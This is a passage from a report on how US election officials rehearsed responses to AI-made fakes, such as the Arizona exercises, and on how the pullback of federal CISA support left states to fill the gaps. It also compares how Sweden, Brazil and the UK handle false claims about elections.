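The best-documented rehearsal took place in Arizona on 15 and 16 December 2023. The secretary of state's office ran it with the Brennan Center and two other organisations. Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties and included election staff, police, IT staff and emergency managers. Most worked in teams of eight to ten, and each team ran a fictional county.

Besides the fake court order, the teams faced AI-written emails and texts designed to steal their passwords, and AI-made photographs that seemed to show an election official involved in a crime. The organisers made everything with tools that were free or cheap and needed no special skill. According to CyberScoop, they also made a video of a local official speaking fluent German, which the official had never learned.

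Each team got a budget that covered only some of the available protective measures, such as backup phone lines or training against password theft. If a team bought the training, the organisers removed the password attack from its scenario. The exercise teaches people to set priorities, but it can't show which measures are worth buying, because the organisers assumed that the training always works.

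Most participants did not learn which material was fake until the end of the second day. By then, many had started asking callers for credentials and were confirming information in group chats with the secretary of state's office and police. This is the most encouraging result, because participants built a way to find out what was true as well as becoming more suspicious. But they were at an event about deception, and no one tested whether they still checked callers a year later.

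Arizona also trained journalists, who would report on a fake. At an exercise in May 2024, a speaker used information from a local reporter's public LinkedIn page to make a false story showing him in an orange jumpsuit, with a New York Times watermark, according to News From The States. The journalists then played election officials, which should help them understand why an office can't always answer in five minutes and which questions it can answer at once.

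A small county can rehearse without a two-day event in a ballroom. Alder County could rehearse its 9 a.m. text in an hour, with a colleague playing the voter, and time how long the correction takes to appear. It should hold one rehearsal on a weekend, when the person who approves statements is away.

By 2026, officials were also preparing for trouble from the federal government. *US officials prepare for chaos as Donald Trump aims to swing midterms*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, draws on interviews with more than 50 state and local officials. Nearly all said they were adopting new strategies against threats that included misinformation, cyberattacks and political interference. California had practised its response to federal agents appearing at polling places.

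### What the federal government stopped supplying

In 2024, as in every federal election since 2018, CISA ran a war room to exchange information with state and local officials, and updated reporters every few hours. The agency was set to be largely absent on election day in 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

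The administration began to pull back early in 2025. Swenson (2026) reported in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* that it had cut about 1,000 of the agency's employees. In March 2025 it stopped funding the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which alerts officials to threats in other states, according to Votebeat (2025), a news site about election administration. In June 2026, Parks (2026) reported in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* that the centre now charges its members and has kept less than 20% of them. Congress directed the administration to restore the money, but in September Padilla and Morelle (2026), two senior Democrats on the committees that oversee elections, wrote that it still had not.

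The administration then tried to rebuild some of this support. CISA held one of its first broad calls with state officials 85 days before the election, according to Landers and Adams of PBS, and published a security plan 40 days before it. Officials told the Associated Press that this help was inadequate and came too late, and some had already paid private companies for similar services.

Some officials no longer wanted the help. Matt Crane, a former Republican county clerk who runs the association of Colorado's local election officials, told Parks that he was discouraging counties from working with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, because he didn't trust what it would do with their data. Mannix and Clark (2026) reported in *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine* that the department's political appointees had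 asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine and hack it. CISA did neither. But Denny Hoskins, Missouri's Republican secretary of state, told NOTUS in *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that he had the utmost confidence in the administration.

States have replaced much of what they lost. Minnesota now gets its security tests and rehearsals from private companies. But its secretary of state, Steve Simon, told NOTUS that intelligence briefings are very difficult to replace because nobody sells them. Georgia received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026. The EI-ISAC planned its own online situation room for election day 2026, where officials could see whether other places faced the same threat.

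For a fabricated notice, the loss matters less than these figures suggest, because the county's denial is urgent and attribution can wait. Alder County doesn't need intelligence to say that it didn't send a text, though it does need other people to find out that the same text reached four more counties or that a foreign government sent it. In October 2024, Bucks County, Pennsylvania, rejected a fake video of a worker destroying ballots on the day it spread, because the envelopes in it weren't the county's. Federal agencies attributed the video to Russian actors the next day.

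### Three other arrangements

Other democracies divide this work differently.

| Country | Body | What it can do about a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Psychological Defence Agency, set up in 2022 | Identify and counter foreign influence, and train other public bodies |
| Brazil | Superior Electoral Court, which also runs the elections | Rule on campaign content and order platforms to remove it |
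| United Kingdom | Electoral Commission | Inform voters and enforce rules on campaign spending and on saying who paid for an advertisement, but not judge whether campaign claims are true |

Sweden's arrangement keeps the agency out of arguments between Swedes. But nobody may know at first who sent a fake, as with the Georgia texts, and a local election office has to answer without waiting to find out.

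Brazil's electoral court has the most power. In October 2022 it gave platforms two hours to remove content it had ruled false, and one hour around election day. In 2024 it banned deepfakes from campaign material. Such orders can stop a fake faster than a correction can, but they make the body that counts the votes a judge of what campaigns may say. The First Amendment would probably prevent most of this in the United States.

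The British arrangement is closest to what an American county can do. The Electoral Commission gives voters a single website where they can enter a postcode to find their polling station, but it doesn't judge campaign claims. Council staff run the polls and post each voter a card with the address. A voter who receives a false message about their polling station can therefore check it against a card they already have.

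### Should a government office judge rumours at all?

Trump and many Republicans in Congress have argued that CISA's tracking of election misinformation was federal overreach and violated the First Amendment. The Department of Homeland Security told NOTUS that CISA's budget under Joe Biden had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering". Part of this criticism is self-interested. In 2020 CISA's rumour page contradicted Trump's claims of fraud, which was one reason he dismissed the agency's director, according to Michigan Public (2025).

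The concern also has nonpartisan grounds. An official who decides which rumours are false has power over political argument, and officials make mistakes. CISA's guide covers false claims and "malinformation", which the agency used to mean true information presented misleadingly. A county clerk who treated true but awkward facts as a threat would deserve the criticism.

An election office can confine itself to facts about voting. CISA's guide advises offices to run a rumour page only on matters where they have the information and expertise. For example, the county chooses its polling places, so nobody is better placed to say that one has not moved. Publishing that correction restricts nobody's speech, because the false message stays up. Asking a platform to delete a post raises a harder question about speech, and a cautious office would ask only when the post gives a false instruction about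 voting or impersonates the office.

Keeping to the facts is harder when the rumour is about fraud. CISA wrote on its page that "robust safeguards" protect ballot drop boxes, a judgement that critics can dispute. It also wrote that outdoor boxes are typically made of heavy metal, bolted to the ground and fitted with tamper-evident seals. Alder County can publish physical details like these about its own boxes and let voters decide whether the protection is enough.

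Many American election officials are elected, often as members of a party, and some run elections in which they are candidates. Even a factual correction from them can look like campaigning. An office can reduce this problem by having lawyers and both parties review draft corrections before the campaign begins, and by having an unelected deputy publish them.
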